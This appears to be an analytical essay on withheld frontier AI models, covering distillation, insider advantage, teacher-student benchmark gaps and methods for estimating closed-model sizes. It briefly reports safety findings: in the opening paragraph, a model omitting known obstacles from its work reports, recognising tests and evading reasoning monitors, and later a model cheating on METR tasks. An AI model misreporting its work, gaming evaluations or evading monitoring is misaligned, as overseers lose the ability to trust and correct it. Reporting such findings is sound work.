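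GPT-6.2 Astra did not fully solve the honesty problem. According to OpenAI's safety report for the release, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's bar for release seems to be an overall judgement rather than a rule that no behaviour may get worse, and outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below it.

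### Rivals who train on the outputs

When a company sells access to its best model, competitors can buy the model's outputs and use them as training data. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 is priced at twice as much as an Opus model, or about $50. At that price, a competitor could buy 10 billion tokens of worked solutions for about $500,000, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

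Fear of distillation has clearly affected how companies release models. Fable 5's safeguards cover attempts at it, and OpenAI says in its safety report for GPT-6.2 that it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. But both companies put these models on sale, which suggests they see distillation as a problem to manage with safeguards. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have even let other developers download their teacher models. The stronger claim, that companies will keep their best models private to prevent distillation, still rests mainly on predictions such as the interviewed researcher's.

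### Competition and the length of the delay

While a company holds back a finished model, the model earns nothing from customers and rivals catch up. Buck and Anders think that companies now release models fairly quickly after training and evaluation, mainly because of competition. OpenAI could wait seven months with GPT-4 because it had a large lead, and they doubt it could wait that long again. Open-weight models are now about four months behind the best closed models on the market, so if a company held back a model only slightly ahead of the market for seven months, a free equivalent might already be available when it was released.

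The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same pressure. OpenAI released it days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and advertised that the model scored higher than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

The table below lists the delays that can be dated at least roughly. "Larger" means larger than what the same company was selling at the time. The last row relies on The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

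| Model | Known to exist internally | General release | Delay | Larger or only newer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022, when pretraining ended | March 2023 | About 7 months | Larger than GPT-3, by outside estimates |
| o1 | November 2023, as a reported project called Q* | September 2024 | About 10 months | Newer; size undisclosed |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | GPT-5, in August 2025, lacked its mathematical ability | "Several months", as planned | Newer; size undisclosed |
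| Claude Mythos Preview | About March 2026 | A later model of its class, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 | About 3 months | Probably larger, judging by Fable 5's price |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 2026 | From 3 September 2026, for most paying customers | At least several weeks | Newer; size undisclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026 | 50 days from cancellation to successor | Newer; no sign that it was larger |
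| Model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | By early October 2026 | Still unreleased on 6 October 2026 | Open-ended | Newer; size undisclosed |

These delays are not strictly comparable because they are measured from different stages of development. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining and include the post-training and safety work needed for a product. The ten months for o1 start at an even earlier stage. Buck and Anders count from November 2023 because Q* existed by then, but it may have been only a promising method. The delay between finishing o1 and releasing it was probably much shorter.

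The date when a delay ends is also uncertain, because companies often release a successor instead of the model they withheld. OpenAI's olympiad model could have contributed to several later products without being sold under its own name. The three-month delay given for Mythos Preview ends with the release of a different model of the same class.

The 2026 delays look shorter than GPT-4's, which fits the argument about competition. But the table can include only disclosed models. If a company trained a model in 2024, used it as a teacher and never mentioned it, that model would have the longest delay of all and would not appear in the table.

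### How far ahead are the insiders?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research and is the "Buck" in the post, has tried to estimate the advantage of working inside an AI company. He compares a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn some months later. His median guess is that the job would be worth as much as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead.

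The figure measures how much useful information an employee gains, not the age gap between internal and public models. "Useful" here means helpful for making AI go well. Shlegeris gives the most weight to knowledge of how companies train models to behave safely, followed by advance knowledge of what new models can do, and then technical advances in algorithms and model design. A company's model could be six months ahead of the market and add little to his figure if staff learned nothing from it that mattered for safety.

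On capabilities alone, he doesn't think employees still learn much faster than outsiders. Outsiders could read Mythos Preview's evaluation results after one month, though they had to wait about three months for general access to a model of its class. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts likewise gave the public some idea of a model's ability before anyone could buy it.

The number is also smaller for Shlegeris than it would be for most people. He already talks to company researchers all the time and hears many of the industry's rumours, so he has less to gain from a job there. Employees mainly see their own company's secrets. He guesses that a technical job at a company would close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and its chief executive.

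Few other people have given estimates. Shlegeris says that company staff he asked gave a similar median, but the poll was informal, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. An average can also obscure rare but very valuable secrets. He says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Knowing those laws could have been far more useful for predicting progress from larger models than a typical 2.5 months of news.

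He expects the advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. It could later grow again if one company used its own AI systems to speed up its research and pulled clearly ahead. That company would have less reason to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. A delay of the same length would also matter more, because AI would progress further each month. Laws could offset some of this. California already requires companies to report to a state agency every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

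GPT-6.2 Astra is an early test of that prediction. OpenAI described it as the first model it had deployed externally that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore had some reason to keep the model for its own research, and sold it anyway. But according to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI still faced competitive pressure to release it.

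## How much weaker is the smaller model when both can be tested?

Outsiders can't test a withheld model, but they can compare a teacher with its students when the developer has published both, or a company's most expensive public model with a cheaper one. The student or cheaper model often scores within a few points of the other on broad tests but far behind on a few narrow ones. These differences give a rough idea of what a withheld model might add, though the true gap could be larger because a company may be withholding a model that is unusually far ahead.

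### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output are the best-documented case, because DeepSeek published the sizes, the training method and the scores. The company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). It did not apply reinforcement learning to these smaller models. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt and its competitive programming rating.

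| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
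| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning, no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | – |

AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The 32-billion-parameter student model has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and scores 3 to 9 percentage points lower. The gap looks wider in direct competition. If Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, R1's 338-point lead means it would beat this student model about seven times out of eight.

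Shrinking the student from 32 to 14 billion parameters lowers scores on most of the tests by only another 3 or 4 points, but the smallest student is much worse. It scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The starting model also matters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is no better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME or Codeforces, and its only clear lead is on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge.

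R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so it needs about as much computation per token as the 32-billion-parameter student. The gap between them therefore reflects total size more than computation. DeepSeek also used the same teacher for every student, so its results can't show whether the smallest students would have done better with a weaker one, as the capacity gap would lead us to expect.

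To find out how much the teacher mattered, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model directly, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The last row of the table shows that model's scores. Distillation closed 78% of the gap between those scores and R1's on AIME, 66% on LiveCodeBench and 43% on GPQA.

The comparison isn't quite even, because R1 went through alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the directly trained model had only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also expects that reinforcement learning would substantially improve the student models, so their scores probably understate what a small model can reach with a good teacher.

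Small models seem to be better at imitating long reasoning than at discovering it. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME, because their longer answers became repetitive. It did help a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialises in mathematics, which scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally tuned version. The distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%. A developer may therefore need a large model to find a way of reasoning that a small one can copy. Guo and colleagues also think that further advances may require stronger base models.

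### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is barely ahead of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, on which Sol scored 52 and Astra 53. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), Sol cost $0.72 per task at its maximum effort setting and Astra cost $3.26.

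Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra for ordinary input and output tokens, and a tenth as much for cached input. If both models used the same tokens, Sol would cost at most 20% as much per task. It costs 22% as much, so it probably uses at least 10% more tokens. Some of its performance may therefore come from working longer.

Sol and Astra are close on most of the tests OpenAI chose to highlight. They tie on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, and Sol is 2.1 points behind on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Astra leads with 68.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at the command line. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* doesn't give Sol's score on that test, but says it is more than double that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* puts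 the cost of the test at $5.47 per task for Sol and $23.80 for Astra.

The tie on DeepSWE is weak evidence that Sol and Astra are equally good at programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also nearly ties with Astra on DeepSWE, at 73.8% to 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Flash scores 19.1% and Astra 57.9%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, not as one distilled from Astra. Astra could still have supplied some of GPT-6.1 Sol's training data, but the scores and prices alone can't establish that.

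The difference in price doesn't prove a difference in size either. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol without disclosing the size of either. The names are no better a guide to size. Wheatley (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* that Sol was the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 but became the middle one in the GPT-6 range.

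### Mythos-class and Opus models

The public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 shows which model is stronger but little about the size of the gap, part of which may be deliberate. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7 doesn't mention distillation.

Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, allows a better comparison. When it came out in June 2026, it scored four points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Opus 5, the next Opus model, overtook it in July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the same publisher, gives Opus 5 a score of 61 at $2.03 per task and Fable 5 a score of 60 at $2.75 per task. Opus 5 costs half as much per token but 74% as much per task, which implies that it used nearly 50% more tokens.

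OpenAI's tables show how much the individual results vary despite the similar averages. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but it had no obvious reason to favour one Claude model over the other.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 87.8 | 73.2 | +14.6 |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into attacks) | 28.4 | 22.0 | +6.4 |
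| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.9 | 56.4 | +4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 63.8 | 63.6 | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.6 | 93.7 | −1.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 69.9 | 73.7 | −3.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 52.6 | −8.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.4 | 30.0 | −8.6 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 17.4 | 26.9 | −9.5 |

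Fable 5's largest lead over Opus 5 is in very hard mathematics, but the test has only about 40 problems, so the lead is about six problems and could be partly luck. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, which is a simpler explanation than size for Fable 5's lead in hacking. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered some of its scores.

Anthropic hasn't described Opus 5 as distilled from Fable 5. It has said that the training data included material generated by other models, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That would be consistent with distillation, but developers use model-generated data for many purposes. The same article describes Anthropic as building "larger, slower" models but lists the parameter count as undisclosed, so the remark about size is a guess.

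Anthropic's prices are also an uncertain guide. Mythos 5 went on sale two months after Mythos Preview, at about half the price. Opus 4.7 has the same price per token as Opus 4.6, but it divides text differently, so the same input can take up to 35% more tokens.

### Age, training and effort

Two commercial models usually differ in much more than size. The cheaper one is often newer, so it benefits from better data and methods. For example, GPT-6 Sol was about five points behind Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but its replacement a week later was one point behind, at almost the same price. Updates can also favour the expensive model. On one version of the index, Fable 5 was a point behind Opus 5, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was 2.6 points ahead.

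Post-training alone can change test scores more than a twentyfold difference in size. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same base model and number of parameters, but V3 scored 39.2% on AIME and R1 scored 79.8%, about 41 points higher. R1 beat its 32-billion-parameter student by only 7 points. If DeepSeek had released V3 and the student but withheld R1, outsiders might have concluded that the smaller model was better.

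Developers can also choose the effort setting at which each model is tested. OpenAI's main tables give each model's best score at any effort setting, while its comparison of Sol with Claude Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench used medium effort. A single model's score can also change. OpenAI reported 64.6% for Astra on Terminal-Bench Science at launch and 68.1% when it introduced Sol at the end of the month. This 3.5-point increase is larger than Sol's deficit on OSWorld.

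### How easy tests hide differences

When both models can answer most of a test's questions, the difference between them can show up only in the few that remain. R1 is only 3 points ahead of its 32-billion-parameter student on MATH-500, but the student gets more than twice as many questions wrong (5.7% against 2.7%). GPQA Diamond has the same problem with newer models. The six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is far behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

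DeepSeek's results show that the measured gap between two models can depend on how hard the test is. R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1 trained only with reinforcement learning, solved 98% of the easy problems on LiveCodeBench, and the finished R1 solved all of them, so a test with only easy problems would have shown almost no gap. On the hard problems, R1-Zero solved 17% and R1 solved 34%.

A composite index can hide differences in the same way, especially if it contains several easy tests. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9. By late September, Astra led by about six points on a newer version, most likely because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Sol's one-point deficit could likewise grow on a harder version, or disappear on one that tests different skills.

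### Which abilities shrink with size?

Recall of rare facts is the ability a smaller model seems most likely to lose. A model can solve many mathematics problems with a few general methods, but it can't work out where an obscure painter was born. It has to have stored the fact, and a model with fewer parameters has less room for such facts.

Fable 5 fits this account if it is larger than the Opus models, but nobody outside Anthropic knows the size of Fable 5 or Opus 5. At launch, Fable 5 had the highest score for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of knowledge, and the greatest breadth across subjects and programming languages. Opus 5 matches it on average but is worse at recalling facts and more likely to make them up, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which gives no figures for this. Despite its strong recall, Fable 5 ranked 15th on a measure of how often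 models admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

DeepSeek's figures offer some indirect support. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME, but only 30.1% against 24.9% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On a Chinese version, R1 scored lower than V3, with 63.7% against 68.0%. Training a model to reason apparently teaches it few new facts. But DeepSeek didn't report SimpleQA scores for the students, so we can't tell from the pair with known sizes whether recall falls faster than reasoning.

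Recall scores also change for reasons other than size. DeepSeek tested versions of R1 with the same number of parameters, and their SimpleQA scores ranged from 17.8% to 30.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8 percentage points more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly than the model it replaced after a week. More guessing doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-6.1 Sol gave wrong answers to 54% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 60% for the earlier model. OpenAI may have changed the model's size without changing its price, but better training is at least as likely.

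Weaker recall may matter less when a model can look things up. With tools, Fable 5 and Opus 5 score almost the same on Humanity's Last Exam. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Opus 5 scores slightly higher, at 90.8% against 87.4% for Fable 5.

The evidence that larger models keep an advantage on the hardest long tasks is much weaker. The main example is Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench Science, but scores on that test depend heavily on recent training. Fable 5 scored 21.4% and, less than three months later, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Fable 5 also did worse than the cheaper Opus 5 on both Terminal-Bench Science and Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Fable 5 is the larger model, its size didn't give it an advantage on these tasks.

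Tests with still longer tasks are unreliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours with them counted as successes, and 71 hours with them left out. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. With uncertainty that wide, a smaller model's time horizon could be several times shorter than a larger model's without the test showing it.

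## How do outsiders estimate the size of a closed model?

Outsiders estimate the size of a closed model from what they can observe as customers, mainly how fast it generates text, how much it costs to use and how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. All three depend on the number of parameters, but also on things developers keep secret, such as profit margins and the model's design.

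### Speed and price

The best-known estimates come from the analysis that Erdil published in December 2024. He started from these speeds and prices for short requests:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Up to 55 | $30 | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 | About 200 billion (estimate) |
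| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 | About 400 billion (estimate) |

GPT-4 was the first model whose size OpenAI kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. The article gives GPT-4's size, 1.8 trillion parameters, only as a reported figure.

To get from speed and price to size, an outsider needs a model of what it costs to generate text. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, later published one in detail. In its simplest form, for a conventional model that uses all its parameters for every token, it is:

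time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × N / memory speed) and (2 × N × batch size / arithmetic speed)

cost per token = time per token × price of chip time / batch size

The batch size is the number of requests that the chips process together. If several chips share the work, their speeds and prices are added together.

Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. To generate a token, the chips have to read all 200 gigabytes from memory. An Nvidia H100 can read about 2.5 terabytes per second in practice, so eight of them take about 10 milliseconds per token, or roughly 100 tokens per second for a single user. At $2 an hour per chip, a million tokens for that user would cost about $45.

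Providers lower this cost by batching requests. The chips read the parameters once and use them for every request in the batch, so the cost falls to about $4.50 per million tokens with 10 requests and $0.90 with 50. Adding requests stops lowering the cost at about 280, when the arithmetic starts to take longer than reading the parameters.

Outsiders run this calculation backwards. They subtract an assumed profit margin (the share of the price left after paying for the chips) from the price and work out how large a model the remainder would pay for. The table does this for GPT-4o's price of $10, assuming the same chips and one byte per parameter.

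| Margin | Left for chips | Batch of 10 | Batch of 25 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | 450 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| 50% | $5 | 220 billion | 560 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 80% | $2 | 90 billion | 220 billion | 450 billion |
| 90% | $1 | 45 billion | 110 billion | 220 billion |

An estimate of around 200 billion is compatible with a margin of 50%, 80% or 90%, depending on the batch size. The price of chips matters just as much. In 2024, Erdil assumed a price of $3 an hour for the newer H200. At that price, every estimate would fall by a third if the chip were no faster. The simple formula also leaves out idle chips and the time chips spend communicating, which would lower the estimates further.

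The speed at which a model generates text helps narrow the range of its possible sizes. A developer can make a model faster by spreading it over more chips, but the chips must exchange intermediate results at every layer, and these delays eventually cancel out the gain. In the fuller version of the 2025 speed model, GPT-4 reaches at most 106 tokens per second, using 460 H100s. GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second for ordinary customers. Erdil therefore used an internal Epoch AI model to compare GPT-4o with hypothetical scaled-down versions of GPT-4, and estimated that it was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, give or take a factor of two.

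Erdil found that the top speed of conventional models falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Given 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, close to the speeds of the fastest providers using Nvidia chips. By the same rule, a conventional model running at GPT-4o's speed would have only about 57 to 128 billion parameters.

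A mixture-of-experts model could be much larger. In the 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3, which has the same 671 billion parameters (37 billion active) as R1, generates 116 tokens per second at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. Selling those tokens at GPT-4o's price would leave a margin of 89%. GPT-4o could therefore have had three times as many parameters as Erdil estimated if OpenAI had used a design as sparse as DeepSeek-V3's. His factor of two assumes that GPT-4o was a scaled-down copy of GPT-4 and doesn't account for the possibility that it was built differently.

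### Why the Claude estimate is looser

Erdil thought a very optimised setup might just break even serving the full GPT-4 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's speed and price. Since Anthropic presumably wanted a profit, he guessed that Sonnet was much smaller. If cost is proportional to size, Sonnet would earn a margin of 78% at 400 billion parameters and 50% at 900 billion.

His later work makes even this range doubtful. In his 2025 model, GPT-4 runs at 61 tokens per second, about Sonnet's speed, and costs $4.53 per million tokens to serve. At that cost, Anthropic could have charged $15 for a model as large as GPT-4 and kept 70% of the price. The $4.53 figure assumes cheaper chips and speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them at once. It also assumes an ideal setup, so the real margin would be lower. Still, under these assumptions, the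 price no longer gives much reason to think Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil also considered that Sonnet hardly slowed down on inputs of 100,000 tokens. A model normally does more work per token as the text gets longer, but how much more depends on its design. Epoch AI later tested how response times grow with input length and found signs that Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models use a design that limits this extra work. OpenAI's models slowed down more sharply. Steady speed on long inputs is therefore ambiguous evidence about a model's size.

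Developers can also sell one model at two speeds. Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 4.8*, which also covers later models, lists a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that is up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. Someone who didn't know this and applied the square-root rule to both versions would conclude that the slower one was about six times as large as the faster one.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a different timing method, which sends long prompts and requests very short answers so that most of the delay comes from reading the prompt. The method uses the delay to estimate the number of layers, then combines this with other clues to estimate the number of parameters. It again assumes a conventional model.

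### Testing what a model remembers

Outsiders can estimate a model's size from how much text it has memorized, without relying on information about chips or prices. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect how much a model can store.

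The method works well on conventional models. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 open ones with 8 to 405 billion parameters, then left out each in turn and predicted its size from the others. All 19 predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. But the curve underestimated 15 of 16 mixture-of-experts models. It put Llama 4 Maverick at 118 billion parameters instead of 400 billion, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro at 198 billion instead of a trillion.

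For this reason Nikolić reports only lower bounds for closed models. The bound is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest conventional model that the closed model clearly beats, whichever is higher. On the 16 mixture-of-experts models, this bound was never too high, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. A bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o is therefore compatible with both Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and a size of a trillion.

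*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size by testing its knowledge of obscure facts, such as the founding years of minor institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among open models released since 2023, newer ones know no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, by contrast, have risen by about 2 points a month for models of the same size, which makes ordinary benchmarks very poor measures of size.

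The test has about 1,300 usable questions, and a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Li calibrated it on 93 open models, including many mixtures of experts. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% band spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. The worst errors were much larger. Li's method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

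Refusals distort the results for closed models in particular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Much of this drop is probably due to refusals, since on one set of hard questions the newer model declined to answer 85% of the time and the older one only 15%. If size alone explained the drop, Anthropic would have shrunk the model more than twentyfold.

The estimates also depend heavily on how one scores the test. Li's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, found that Li's code didn't match the paper's description of the scoring, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though they didn't trust that number either. Li replied that the method could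 not yet reliably size closed models, and listed defensible scoring choices that put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. The revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

### Do the methods agree?

The table compares the two memory tests. The GPT-4o figure in the last column applies Li's calibration to the model's published score of 65.4%.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's curve | Li's estimate | Li's 90% band |
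|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 139 billion | About 390 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |

The two estimates for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18. They don't strictly contradict each other, because Nikolić's curve tends to underestimate the size of mixtures of experts. But GPT-4.1 also almost never declines to answer Li's questions, which raises its score.

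The methods are easier to reconcile for Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the model at 52 tokens per second and $25 per million output tokens. Erdil's 2025 figures imply that Anthropic could serve a model the size of GPT-4 at that speed and keep about 80% of the price. All three methods are therefore consistent with a size between one and two trillion parameters, but none establishes it.

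Li's test gives little support to the claim that GPT-4o was an eighth of GPT-4's size. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, only 3.2 points more than GPT-4o, which suggests it was about 1.6 times as large. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with 1.8 trillion near the top of the uncertainty band. The bands are too wide to rule out an eightfold difference, and GPT-4o may have learned more facts per parameter because OpenAI trained it later and probably on more text. Speed and price are still good evidence that GPT-4o was considerably cheaper to run than GPT-4, but it is much less certain how many fewer parameters it had.

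### Was Erdil's forecast right?

Erdil forecast with 80% confidence that most of the next-generation models he expected in the first half of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would be larger than GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed the sizes of those models, so outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

Some large models arrived on schedule. OpenAI called GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, its largest model yet. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. The unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth would also count.

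Musk's remark also allows a rare check on size estimates for closed models. Li estimates that Grok 3 has 2.1 trillion parameters and Grok 4 has 2.0 trillion. Both estimates are about a third below Musk's figure, well within the band.

The memory tests don't help much with the models Erdil named. Li estimates that GPT-5 has about 2 trillion parameters, but the range is 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, so GPT-5 is about as likely to be smaller than GPT-4 as larger. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.1, an update to one of the Claude 4 models, is about 850 billion, with a range up to 2.7 trillion, and refusals probably bias it downward.

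The largest open model in Li's calibration set, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, fewer than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4, and most open models of the 2025 generation had far fewer. The forecast was therefore wrong if "most next-generation models" includes open models. If it means only the flagships of the leading American companies, the forecast was probably right about several of them, but there is no good evidence that it was right about most. Both conclusions assume that the reported figure for GPT-4 is correct.

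### The teacher stays out of reach

All these methods measure the model that answers the customer's request. If a developer distils a 2-trillion-parameter teacher into a 200-billion-parameter student and serves only the student, outsiders see the speed and running costs of a 200-billion-parameter model. The developer might charge more to recover the cost of the teacher, but to outsiders the higher price would look like a higher profit margin or a slightly larger student.

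A commenter on the post by Sturb and LawrenceC raised the possibility that a model distilled from a very large one might know so many facts that a memory test would overestimate its size. Another replied that distillation shouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't give a small model more room to store facts. Meta's models are consistent with the reply. Meta distilled Maverick from the larger Behemoth, yet Nikolić's curve puts Maverick at less than a third of its true size. This is only weak evidence, because the curve underestimates most mixtures of experts.

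Shared mistakes are a more promising clue to a model's origins. Li compares the wrong answers that two models give to very obscure questions. Models from different companies rarely make the same mistake, while versions of one model often give the same wrong answer on 30% to 55% of the questions that both get wrong. Rates between 10% and 30% suggest a common ancestor or distillation. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched several other companies' models at rates of 36% to 50%, and Li thinks this may be because it was trained on a mixture of their outputs. But the comparison requires answers from both models, so outsiders can link a distilled model to its teacher only if they can query the teacher too.

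## How does the gap distort public evidence about scaling?

A withheld teacher model can make larger models look more or less worthwhile than they are, depending on what a researcher plots. An invented example shows both errors. Last year, a developer used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that scored 50 on a benchmark, and released it. This year, the developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher that scores 65, and keeps it private. It then uses the teacher to help train a student with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and releases the student, which scores 60.

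### Three slopes from one developer

Researchers often express the return to scale as the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in training compute:

slope = gain in score / log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

The same developer can have very different slopes, depending on which score and which compute go into the formula:

| Compared with last year's model | Increase in compute | Gain in score | Points per tenfold increase |
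|---|---|---|---|
| Student's score, student's recorded compute | 2-fold | 10 | 33 |
| Teacher's score, teacher's compute | 10-fold | 15 | 15 |
| Student's score, compute for both models | 12-fold | 10 | 9 |

Only the teacher's slope measures what the developer gained by training a larger model. The student's slope is more than twice as high because the student benefited from the teacher's compute, which outsiders don't count. The slope of 9 understates what larger models can do because it is based on the student's score. It measures how much the developer's product improved for the compute spent on training both models. Counting the compute used to run the teacher over the student's text would lower this slope slightly further, unless the developer used codistillation.

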